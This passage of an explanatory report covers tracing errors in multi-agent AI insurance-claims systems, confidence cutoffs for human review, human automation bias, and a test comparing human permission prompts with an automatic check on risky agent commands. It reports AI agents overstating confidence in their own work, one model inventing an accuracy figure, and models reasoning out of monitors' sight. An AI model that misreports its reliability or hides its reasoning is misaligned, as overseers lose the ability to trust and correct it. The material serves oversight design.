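| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |

Adding inputs and metadata together raises step accuracy from 17% to 30%. The paper reports this gain of 13 percentage points as a 76% improvement, which is the relative increase. Inputs alone add 6 points and metadata alone adds 2, so an insurer needs both to get most of the benefit. For example, to judge whether the cover agent misused its input, an investigator needs to know both the input and the agent's instructions.

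If a model given the full log were as accurate on the insurer's 185 wrong claims as it was in the tests, it would name the right agent in about 122 and the right step in about 56. In the tests, the model also had the correct final answer to each task, as an insurer does after a successful complaint. Without that answer, step accuracy fell from 30% to 26%.

Collecting the inputs requires few changes to the agents. Chen and colleagues placed a small middleware program between the agents and the language model. It saves every request, forwards it to the model and saves the reply. It also records the model's tool calls and, where visible, their results.

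In 145 of the 270 failures that Zhao and colleagues studied, an investigator needed an image to establish at least one important fact. If an agent reads a scanned invoice, the log should include the scan as well as the agent's description of it, because the description may contain the error.

Full logs are long and can expose private information. Huo and colleagues note that the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any one failure. Claims files also contain medical and financial details, and copying these into a log could let more people see them. Personal identifiers were removed from the TraceElephant traces before release, but an insurer may need some of those details to investigate a claim. The insurer would have to restrict who can open the log and decide how long to keep it.

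Even a complete log leaves out reasoning that a model never writes down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Why early planning errors stay hidden

Chen and colleagues also divided the failures by when they happened. On Magentic-One, the diagnosing model found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. Most of Magentic-One's failures happen early, where the model found the smallest share.

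An early mistake in a plan can look sensible. For example, a customer renews a policy in May and has a burst pipe in June, but in its plan, the orchestrator tells the cover agent to check the old policy. The cover agent reads that policy correctly, and the loss agent correctly applies the old limit to the repair bill. The first sign of trouble is a complaint about the payment. An investigator who starts from the payment finds that the limit matches the policy in the file and may stop there.

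Plans can also fail by leaving something out. If the orchestrator's plan doesn't include checking whether the leak was slow or sudden, the trace will contain no wrong answer to that question. Mistakes in later steps are usually easier to see, because they leave an error message or conflicting figures.

Magentic-One also searches and replans in long rounds, which put more entries between a bad plan and its result. Chen and colleagues think this explains the pattern. On CaptainAgent and SWE-Agent, accuracy was about the same from beginning to end, so hidden early errors may be mainly a problem for orchestrators that keep revising their plans.

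This could mislead an insurer about where its errors start. Suppose 50 failures begin in the first third of the work and 50 in the last. At Magentic-One's rates, a model would correctly locate 4 of the early ones and 26 of the late ones. A manager who counted only the diagnoses that staff could confirm would wrongly blame most of the failures on the workers rather than the plans.

The experts' own labels better indicate how often the planner is responsible. In TraceElephant, orchestrators and planners caused between 18% and 29% of failures, depending on the system. Agents that searched the web, edited code or did other practical work caused about half. In the rough calculation based on the LangGraph experiment, an orchestrator lost its advantage over a pipeline once it started about 58% of its team's errors. The orchestrators and planners in TraceElephant were well below that level, but the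 calculation counted only how many agents an error reaches, not how much damage it does.

### What each arrangement records

A pipeline makes it easy to find the station where a mistake happened. If the insurer saves the record at each of the three handoffs between its four stations, an investigator can start by comparing the middle one with the customer's file. If that record is right, the mistake came later; if not, it came earlier. Repeating this check on the remaining stations finds the mistake in at most two comparisons for four stations and six for forty.

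This works only if a wrong record stays wrong until the end and the investigator can recognise it. The slow leak would be hard to find this way because the reading station's record has no field for it and everything in the record is true, so an investigator has to look for missing information as well as errors. The handoffs also narrow the failure only to a station, where an agent may have taken twenty actions.

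When Chen and colleagues had language models search for the failed step by repeatedly halving the trace, the models found it only 13% of the time. An ordinary trace has no finished record in the middle for the model to test, so the model has to pick the half that looks more suspicious.

Under tiered command, the orchestrator's log has every assignment next to its result. An investigator can use it to tell a bad instruction from a bad piece of work. The orchestrator is at fault if the assignment was "check the old policy", and the cover agent is at fault if it was "check the policy in force on 12 June". But the log normally has only the worker's summary of the work, so the investigator also needs the loss agent's own record to find out why it listed a freezer.

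In a mesh, each agent logs only its own part of a claim. If the claim went from reading to cover, back to reading and on to loss, someone has to put the agents' log entries in order, which is difficult if the logs lack a common claim number or their clocks are out of sync. A shared transcript helps, but if it leaves out the results of tool calls, the plumber's report that prompted a transfer may be in only one agent's log.

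The insurer can fix much of this without appointing an orchestrator. If all agents reach their language models through the same middleware, the middleware records their work in order in one place. Huo and colleagues also recommend OpenTelemetry, a common standard for traces, so that agents built with different software describe their steps in the same way.

This comparison is not based on a direct test. Who&When and TraceElephant include systems with a central controller and a single-agent system, SWE-Agent, but no fixed pipeline or mesh, so their scores can't show how much easier a failure is to find when the insurer changes the arrangement.

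### Why human steps are the worst recorded

The middleware records calls to language models, which employees don't make. The log can contain every word of the input to an agent's step but may contain only "approved, 14:32" for an employee's. That entry doesn't show whether the employee opened the invoices or read only the recommendation, and a phone call to the customer may leave no record.

TraceElephant's rule can assign a failure to the last person who should have caught it, but is harder to apply fairly because the log doesn't show whether that person saw the evidence. If the screen displayed the total without the list of items, the approver couldn't have noticed the freezer, and an investigator would do better to start with the screen's designer.

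An insurer can easily record more of this by saving the version of the case that the employee saw, the documents they opened, any change they made and a short reason for the decision. It should treat the reason with caution, since people may not remember afterwards what persuaded them. Employees may object to having every document they open recorded, particularly if managers use the records to measure their speed. The insurer could limit access to the records to cases where a payment turned out to be wrong.

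Replaying a human step is harder than replaying an agent's, because the employee remembers the case. The insurer can instead give the same file and recommendation to several other employees. If most of them also approve the freezer, the insurer should look for the cause in the file and the screen before it looks at the first employee.

### Running the task again

Replay is the most direct way to test a suspected step. In TraceElephant, the diagnosing agent proposes up to three suspect steps and says what should have happened at each. The system then reruns the task up to the suspected step, changes the input so that the agent avoids the mistake, and checks whether the problem returns in the next three steps. For the kitchen claim, it would tell the loss agent to list only items with an invoice, then check whether the freezer disappeared from the list.

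This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct answers in 220. Agent accuracy hardly changed. Chen and colleagues describe the step improvement as 10%, which is again a relative figure. They stop each replay after three steps because longer reruns increasingly differ for unrelated reasons, such as a tool that returns something new. The replay therefore tests whether a correction helps within those steps, but not whether the whole task would have succeeded.

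An agent may also behave differently on a second run even without a correction. If it invents a freezer in only one run out of ten, a single rerun without the error is weak evidence that the correction worked, so the insurer would have to repeat the step several times with and without the correction. The rerun must also use a copy of the payment system, or it could pay the customer twice.

Access to a working copy also helps with simpler questions than which step failed. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) describes a judge that can run code and tests while it investigates failed programming tasks. The judge had to identify only the kind of cause, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task, and not one step in a long trace. Its best version reached an agreement of 0.833 with human annotators, compared with 0.929 among the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Weaker models too often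 attributed the agent's mistakes to the task.

### Following the information backwards

A trace lists steps in order, but the step just before a failure may have nothing to do with it. Liao and colleagues use a model to turn the trace into a graph showing which steps used information from which others. Their method then follows these links backwards from the wrong final answer. In the kitchen claim, the links lead from the payment to the loss total, and then to the list of items, which includes a freezer not linked to any invoice.

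The model then goes through the linked steps in order and marks where an error appeared, spread or was corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Each search can yield two suspect steps. For each one, the model judges, without rerunning anything, whether fixing that step would have prevented the failure.

With GPT-4o, this method found the right step in 33% of the longer Who&When traces and 50% of the shorter ones. When simply shown the whole trace, the model found it in 5% and 16%. Without the search for spreading errors, accuracy on the longer traces fell to 2%. Wang and colleagues' DCFA method also builds a graph, but its test for a link is stricter, because the earlier step must be both necessary and sufficient for the later one.

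By late 2026, the best models did about as well without a graph. Opus 5 scored 36% and 51% in Zheng and colleagues' test when asked directly for the failed step, although they used only part of the benchmark. A graph might help Opus 5 too, but when Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three newer open models, all three did worse, possibly because the method suited how GPT-4o behaves.

### Planted errors are easier to find

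Some advertised scores are much higher than any of these because the researchers planted the errors. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 such failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to a certain step, inserting a fault and letting the run continue. Researchers can produce thousands of examples this way, and they know which step failed without asking experts.

Duan and colleagues' word-matching program found the exact failed step in 91% of the planted failures they tested, and in 87% when they hid the task description and the main content words. On TraceElephant's natural failures, it found the step in 27%, after training on that benchmark's own examples. The program may therefore be detecting the form of planted errors, which a real misreading of a policy doesn't have. An insurer buying a diagnosis tool should ask for its accuracy on natural failures, and preferably test it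 on old claims whose errors staff have already traced.

Planted failures can still be useful for training. *AgenTracer* (2026) combines them with replays of real failures to train a small model, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18% on Who&When.

A tool can also help without being right the first time. In Duan and colleagues' test on 126 natural Who&When failures, the program's first three choices included the step that failed 78% of the time. Three random choices would have included it 35% of the time, because the traces average only about nine steps. Checking the three suggestions first would still save a person some reading, provided they went back to the full trace when none made sense.

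### Checks that narrow the search

Checks at each boundary can record where an error is during the run. If a claim in a forty-step run passes a sound check at step 10 and fails the next one at step 20, an investigator only has to read steps 11 to 20. Huo and colleagues describe a method called AgentRx that creates such checks for an existing trace. A model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy, tests every step against them and gives the violations to a judge, which then has much less to read than the full trace.

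A weak check can lead people to look for the failure in the wrong steps. If the check after the reading station only confirms that a policy number is present, a pass doesn't mean that the number is right. The log should record what each check tested, so that nobody rules out the first ten steps just because a weak check passed.

For the kitchen claim, the useful check is that every item on the loss agent's list has the number of an invoice in the file. A simple program can check this before the claim leaves the loss agent. It would have rejected the freezer at step 4 and identified both the agent and the missing invoice, so the checking agent at step 6 would not have had to catch the error.

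## Sending cases to people by confidence cutoff

A program can reject an item without an invoice number, but nobody can write a rule like that for every mistake. Employees also can't read every claim in full. Many systems therefore have the agent estimate how likely its result is to be right, then compare that estimate with a confidence cutoff.

### Where to put the cutoff

Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer $E$ dollars, a review costs $R$, and the reviewer gets a share $h$ of the reviewed claims wrong. If the agent is right with probability $p$, accepting its decision costs $(1-p)E$ on average. A review costs $R + hE$, because the reviewer's mistakes are as expensive as the agent's. The review is cheaper when

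$$(1-p)E > R + hE, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - h - \frac{R}{E}$$

With $E = 200$, $R = 10$ and $h = 0.02$, the cutoff is 0.93. A claim with a confidence of 0.90 costs 20 dollars on average without a review and 14 with one, so it should go to a person. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time instead of 2%, the cutoff falls to 0.85. The same claim now costs 30 dollars with a review, so the insurer should accept the agent's decision. A manager who responds to many mistakes among reviewed claims by sending more claims to review would increase the losses.

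The insurer has to measure $h$ on the claims that reviewers actually receive, because these are harder than average and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

Cutoffs based on costs are much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify an input. The system declines when its most likely answer has a probability below a cutoff set by the relative costs of an error and a rejection. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the equivalent for AI agents, $1 - R/E$. This is the formula above with $h = 0$, since they treat the person's decision as correct by definition. Their formula would give the insurer a cutoff of 0.95, so a claim at 0.94 would go to review at a cost of 14 dollars, although accepting it costs only 12.

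### Learning what each person is good at

A single value of $h$ treats an employee as equally reliable on every claim. "Learning to defer" is a family of methods that drops this assumption. The developer trains a model to answer and, together with it, a "rejector" that decides whether the model or a person should handle each case. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the ideal rule for a case $x$ with correct answer $y$. If $m$ is the person's answer, the system should defer when

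$$P(m = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_{k} P(y = k \mid x)$$

The left side is the person's chance of being right on this case, and the right side is the best chance any model could have from the information in $x$. Adding the cost of a review gives the cutoff formula with a separate $h$ for each case. An employee who misreads 1% of handwritten plumbers' invoices should get those claims when the model's confidence is below 0.94. If the same employee misjudges 20% of cracked foundations, the cutoff for those is 0.75.

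*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Madras and others (2018), who included the expert's performance in the training objective. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag showed that common training methods based on confidence could miss the best rule even with unlimited data. Their solution adds "send to a person" as a label, so the model chooses directly among that, "pay" and "refuse".

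All this requires records of how each person did on similar cases. The insurer has few such records for a new employee. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) proposes inferring a person's strengths from a handful of past decisions.

People's reliability also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether a person's recent decisions were right and sends that person fewer cases when accuracy drops. In tests with simulated experts, it outperformed ordinary learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The system depends on timely feedback, however, and an insurer would find out about mistakes much later, perhaps only when a customer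 complains.

### When 0.95 means 0.85

The cutoff formula assumes the agent is well calibrated, meaning that it gets 95% of claims right when its stated confidence is 0.95. Suppose it gets only 85% of those claims right. They still pass the 0.93 cutoff, and the insurer loses an average of 30 dollars on each, when a review would have cost 14. If the agent overstates its confidence by 0.10, the insurer's 0.93 cutoff is in effect a cutoff of 0.83.

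Agents can be much further off than this. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
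| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Agents that saw only the task, before any attempt, had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models, although the differences were within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing agent's confidence.

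AUROC matters to an insurer whose staff can check only 100 of 1,000 claims when 185 of them are wrong. A random selection would include 18 or 19 of the wrong ones. If the confidence scores of right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width, checking the 100 claims with the lowest scores finds about 27 wrong ones at an AUROC of 0.58 and about 69 at 0.85.

Better calibration doesn't by itself improve this selection. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence estimates to fit the actual results, which cut the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and success rate) from 0.42 to 0.01. The order of the estimates stayed the same, so the same tasks still looked the most doubtful. In an extreme case, an agent could be perfectly calibrated on the insurer's 1,000 claims by giving every claim a confidence of 0.815, but all of them would fall below the 0.93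 cutoff and go to a person.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced the calibration error to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For Claude it also seemed to improve the ranking, from 0.55 to 0.64, though with only 100 tasks this could be chance. Asking for bugs raised the cost of each check from $0.23 to $0.52.

These models are about a year old and succeeded on a minority of very hard tasks, so the gaps may be smaller for routine claims. But overconfidence also appears outside programming. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 agents were overconfident on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

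### Confidence over a long task

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to finish the task successfully. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B did simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps each. Its forecasts averaged 12 percentage points below the actual success rate over the first ten steps and 42 points above it over the last ten. Averaging over the whole run would hide much of this error, because the underestimates and overestimates partly cancel. Llama-3.1-8B was overconfident throughout, by 30 points early and 83 points late. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that answered research questions in a few steps, was also overconfident at every step.

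In the household test, a simple formula that used only the step number predicted success better than Qwen's own forecast (AUROC 0.755 against 0.533). Runs still going near the step limit usually failed, and the forecasts hardly reflected this. An insurer could likewise send a claim to a person once the agent reaches its fortieth action, whatever confidence it states.

Waiting for the agent's stated confidence to drop can also waste the time in which a person could help. In the Qwen runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through, and the agent's stated confidence in that action averaged 0.86. Only 10% of those runs succeeded.

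*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that tools for gathering evidence make agents severely overconfident, while tools for verifying results keep their confidence closer to their performance. An agent handling a storm claim, for example, could become too confident after finding three web pages about the weather.

Developers can also train agents to forecast better. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent for matching its confidence at each step to the final outcome of the task. In the household simulator, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. With recorded runs from three simulated environments, training raised the AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reports that a running estimate based on all the steps so far still predicts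 success during a stretch of the task where the signal from the current step alone does not.

### Four confident steps and one doubtful claim

A confidence cutoff applied to each step can be unsafe for a whole claim, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. If each of a claim's four steps has a confidence of 0.95, all four pass a cutoff of 0.93. But if errors are independent, the whole claim is right only 81% of the time. Accepting it costs about 37 dollars on average, while a single review at the end would cost 14.

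The insurer could raise the cutoff at each station to 0.9825. The formula allows a 7% chance of error for the whole claim, or 1.75% for each of the four stations if split equally. This keeps the total within 7% however the errors are related, because the chance that at least one station fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But a claim with 0.95 confidence at all four stations would now stop for a person four times.

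Multiplying the four confidences and comparing the product with 0.93 requires only one review, but the product can be badly wrong when errors are related. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so the product is 0.25. The true chance that both succeed is 0.5 if both need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

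In the household test, steps tended to succeed or fail together. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs completed all 20 without an error. Relying on the product would therefore have sent too many cases to people.

An agent's stated confidences usually err in the other direction, toward overconfidence. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues chained four unrelated questions. Calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions to 0.36 to 0.53 for the chain, mostly because the overconfidence compounded. A small model trained to predict the whole chain's success from the same four confidences corrected most of this error. An insurer can train such a model on closed claims if it knows which payments turned out to be right.

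### More cases than reviewers

The formula doesn't limit how many claims fall below the cutoff. Suppose 300 of the day's 1,000 claims score below 0.93 and the staff can review only 100. Either the queue grows by 200 claims a day, or somebody lowers the cutoff until no more than 100 claims fall below it.

If the hundredth least certain claim has a confidence of 0.80, the real cutoff is now 0.80. A claim at 0.85 goes through unreviewed and loses 30 dollars on average, whereas a review would have cost 14. Unless someone records the new cutoff, managers will go on believing that a person sees every claim below 0.93. Recording it also lets them work out what more staff are worth. Reviewing one more claim at 0.80 prevents an average loss of $(0.20 - 0.02) \times 200 = 36$ dollars, so even overtime at three times the usual cost would pay for itself.

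Lowering the cutoff can still be the right response to a backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate the best policy when reviewers work through a queue. Each new case adds to the time that it and later cases spend waiting. If that delay costs $W$ dollars, the insurer's cutoff becomes

$$1 - h - \frac{R + W}{E}$$

If a delay costs 10 dollars, the cutoff falls from 0.93 to 0.88, and it rises again as the queue clears. Saketos and colleagues assume the experts are always right, so $h$ is zero in their version. In their simulations on medical questions, a policy that ignored the queue cost far more than one that accounted for it when reviewers were slow, but no more when they could handle every case at once.

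Their system also has to estimate the model's accuracy at each level of confidence, using only the cases it sends to a person. If it treats 0.90 as safe too early, it stops sending those cases and gets no reviews that would reveal the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. An insurer could instead have people review a few randomly chosen claims from above the cutoff.

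### Cutoffs with a statistical guarantee

A manager who wants to promise that at most 5% of decisions will be wrong needs to know which confidence cutoff achieves that. Dou, Lian and Li (2026) point out in *Conformal Cascade* that raw confidence scores aren't enough to choose one, because the error rate at any cutoff depends on the model and the mix of cases. They use conformal prediction, which sets the cutoff from past cases with known answers.

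In this method, a model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score is one minus its share of the attempts. Suppose that in 16 attempts the model answers "pay in full" 10 times, "pay in part" four times, and "refuse" and "ask for documents" once each. The scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. The system keeps every answer whose score is at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.50, only "pay in full" remains, and the system accepts it. With a limit of 0.80, two answers remain, and the system sends the case to a stronger model or, in the insurer's version, to a person.

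To find the limit for an error level $\alpha$, the developer takes $n$ past cases, notes the score of the correct answer in each, and sorts the scores from low to high. The limit is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 500 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is the 476th score. The remaining answers will include the correct one in at least 95% of new cases. This holds even for a badly calibrated model, but such a model will leave more than one answer more often and so send more cases to people.

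The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble past ones as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. A storm that brings in a thousand roof claims, or a change in the policy wording, breaks that condition. *RouteNLP* (2026), which sets such limits from 500 examples for each task and model, therefore recommends them as a starting point alongside continued monitoring.

The 95% is also an average over all cases, including the ones that go to people. Suppose the correct answer is missing for 50 of 1,000 claims, and the system decides 400 claims by itself. All 50 could be among those 400, which would make 12.5% of the automatic decisions wrong.

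*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three models that debated exam questions with ten possible answers. In 586 cases the models agreed on a wrong answer, so a rule that stopped at agreement would have accepted all of them. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the conformal method left more than one answer, or none, in 81.9% of these cases and would have sent those to a person. Ordinary cutoffs, tuned on the same past cases, caught about as many. The conformal method's advantages are its guarantee and the shortlist, which lets the reviewer see which answers are still plausible.

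### A cutoff in breast screening

The MASAI trial tested a cutoff in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support, and later excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

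| | AI support | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that radiologists did 44.2% less screen reading in the AI group. The other figures are the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

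Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just inside that limit. The trial therefore shows that the AI-supported process did not miss many more cancers, but not that it missed fewer. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89), but Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively.

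This is strong evidence that a score can direct human attention well when used cautiously. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, and the score only determined whether it got a second. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the cutoff and how much from the detection support. The score measured the risk of cancer, not the AI's confidence in its own answer. An insurer's nearest equivalent would be to score each claim for the risk that it is fraudulent or the payment is wrong, and have one employee review ordinary claims and two review the riskiest.

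*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined older mammograms from a sample with an unusually high number of cancers. If nobody had read the mammograms the AI scored 1 to 5, radiologists would have had 54% fewer to read, but the unread mammograms would have included those for 15 of the 949 cancers radiologists had found.

The same cutoff can also select different cases after a software update. In the comparison of software versions, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. A clinic that updates the software but keeps the cutoff at 10 changes which women get a second reader. An insurer has the same problem whenever it replaces the model behind an agent.

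### At each station or over the whole claim

A pipeline can apply a cutoff at every station, while an orchestrator can apply one to the whole claim. Station cutoffs stop a doubtful claim early, so if the reading agent is unsure of the policy number, a person can see at once what to check and correct it before three more agents use it. But no single station's cutoff accounts for the combined uncertainty across stations, or catches a date of loss that is later than the invoice date.

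An orchestrator can see both, and sends each claim to a person at most once. It has to act before the payment, because a review is most useful while someone can still undo the mistake. It also needs a better score than its own opinion. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read other agents' responses and code and estimated how often a repeat of the analysis would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual results at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and at 0.18 when there was none. Most estimates were between 30 and 70 out of 100, whatever the analysis. A score fitted to the outcomes of closed claims should work better, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes one that uses the whole record of a run instead of only its last step.

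*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared one error budget for a whole system with separate budgets for its stages. Three models of increasing strength tried each question in turn until one was confident enough for the system to accept its answer. A stage's share of the risk is the proportion of all questions on which the system accepts a wrong answer from that stage. If a stage answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the system's risk.

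Separate budgets reduced accepted errors by 1.3 to 2 percentage points on three benchmarks, and when a check failed, they showed which stage had exceeded its share. But the comparison allowed the system to accept wrong answers on up to 45% of all questions, which no insurer would tolerate. The stages were also alternatives for answering the same question, so each accepted error came from only one stage. In a claims pipeline, every claim passes through all four stations and can pick up more than one error, so the sum of the shares is only an upper limit on the number of wrong claims.

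The insurer can combine the two by setting a strict cutoff at stations whose mistakes are expensive to undo and checking one fitted score for the whole claim before payment. A pipeline can do this without an orchestrator if the program that runs it collects the scores from all the stations.

In a mesh, the agent that holds the claim often decides whether to involve a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that choice by telling them how accurate their prediction was likely to be and letting them act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at a stated accuracy of 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so readily that its estimated halfway point was above 100%. Whether a claim reaches a person could therefore depend on which agent holds it.

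Instructions helped only some models. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, it made the cheaper choice 64% of the time, compared with 62% when it wasn't told. Letting it also reason at length before deciding raised this to 79%. Training it to write out the cost calculation raised it to 100%, but only when the model was given the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made one up, and its choices were right about 84% of the time. In a mesh, the insurer would do better to have the software that carries the handoffs do this calculation, using the same cutoff for every agent and correcting separately for each model's overconfidence.

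## Whether people check the work or trust it by default

The cutoff of 0.93 is based on a reviewer error rate of only 2%, which is plausible if the employee reviewing the claim opens the invoices. If the employee just reads the agent's recommendation, sees nothing odd and clicks "approve", their error rate is the same as the agent's, and the insurer spends 10 dollars on a review that changes nothing.

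Pilots trusted automation too much long before language models existed. Researchers call it complacency when people monitor an automated system less than they should, and automation bias when they follow its advice instead of looking at the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both, which researchers had usually studied separately, and proposed a single explanation based on attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, as when a claims employee answers customers' calls while an agent's cases pile up.

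Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system missed it, as when an employee overlooks a slow leak that the agent didn't mention. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice that other available information contradicts, as when an employee pays for a freezer because the agent listed it, though the file contains no invoice.

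### Missing what the machine misses

Skitka's *Automation* reports a series of experiments for NASA that measured both errors. In the first, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid missed six events and gave wrong advice on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were.

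Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter followed it every time.

The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to 88.7% of all events, compared with 83.7% for students without it. But the aid alone was right on 88% of events, so a person with perfect gauges added almost nothing to it. Overestimating the aid doesn't seem to be the reason, because the students thought it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%.

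A later experiment tested whether people see the contrary evidence and discount it, or never look at it. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer and followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that the commission errors in the simulator probably came from not checking the gauges, although these were on the same screen as the aid's messages. If that holds for claims, putting the invoices on the employee's screen isn't enough to get the employee to read them.

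### Reasons for not looking

Errors are often rare. If 1% of claims are wrong, an employee has to open 100 files, on average, to find one mistake. Opening them takes effort, and the insurer gets the benefit. The employee may also assume that someone else has checked. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

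Skipping a check is sometimes sensible. At the earlier costs of 10 dollars for a review and 200 dollars for a wrong payment, a check that catches half of all errors saves an average of 100 dollars per wrong claim, so it pays for itself only if more than 10% of claims are wrong. A first check therefore pays for itself when 185 claims in 1,000 are wrong. If a colleague has already caught half of those errors, about 9% of the claims are still wrong, and a second check costs slightly more than it saves.

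The second employee is therefore right to skim, as long as the first one checked the work. If the first also skimmed, expecting the second to check it, both are over-trusting the agent.

### One dangerous command

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user's permission before each action. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these prompts on several plans with an automatic check that blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the prompts with the automatic check.

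A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the automatic check the same commands. Four figures in the table (137, 110, 910 and 116) can be calculated from the ones Anthropic states.

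| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the automatic check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

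Anthropic sells the product that contains the automatic check and published these results to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers also had little at stake. A programmer who could lose a week of their own work would probably read a command to delete files more carefully than someone paid to finish a session in a test environment.

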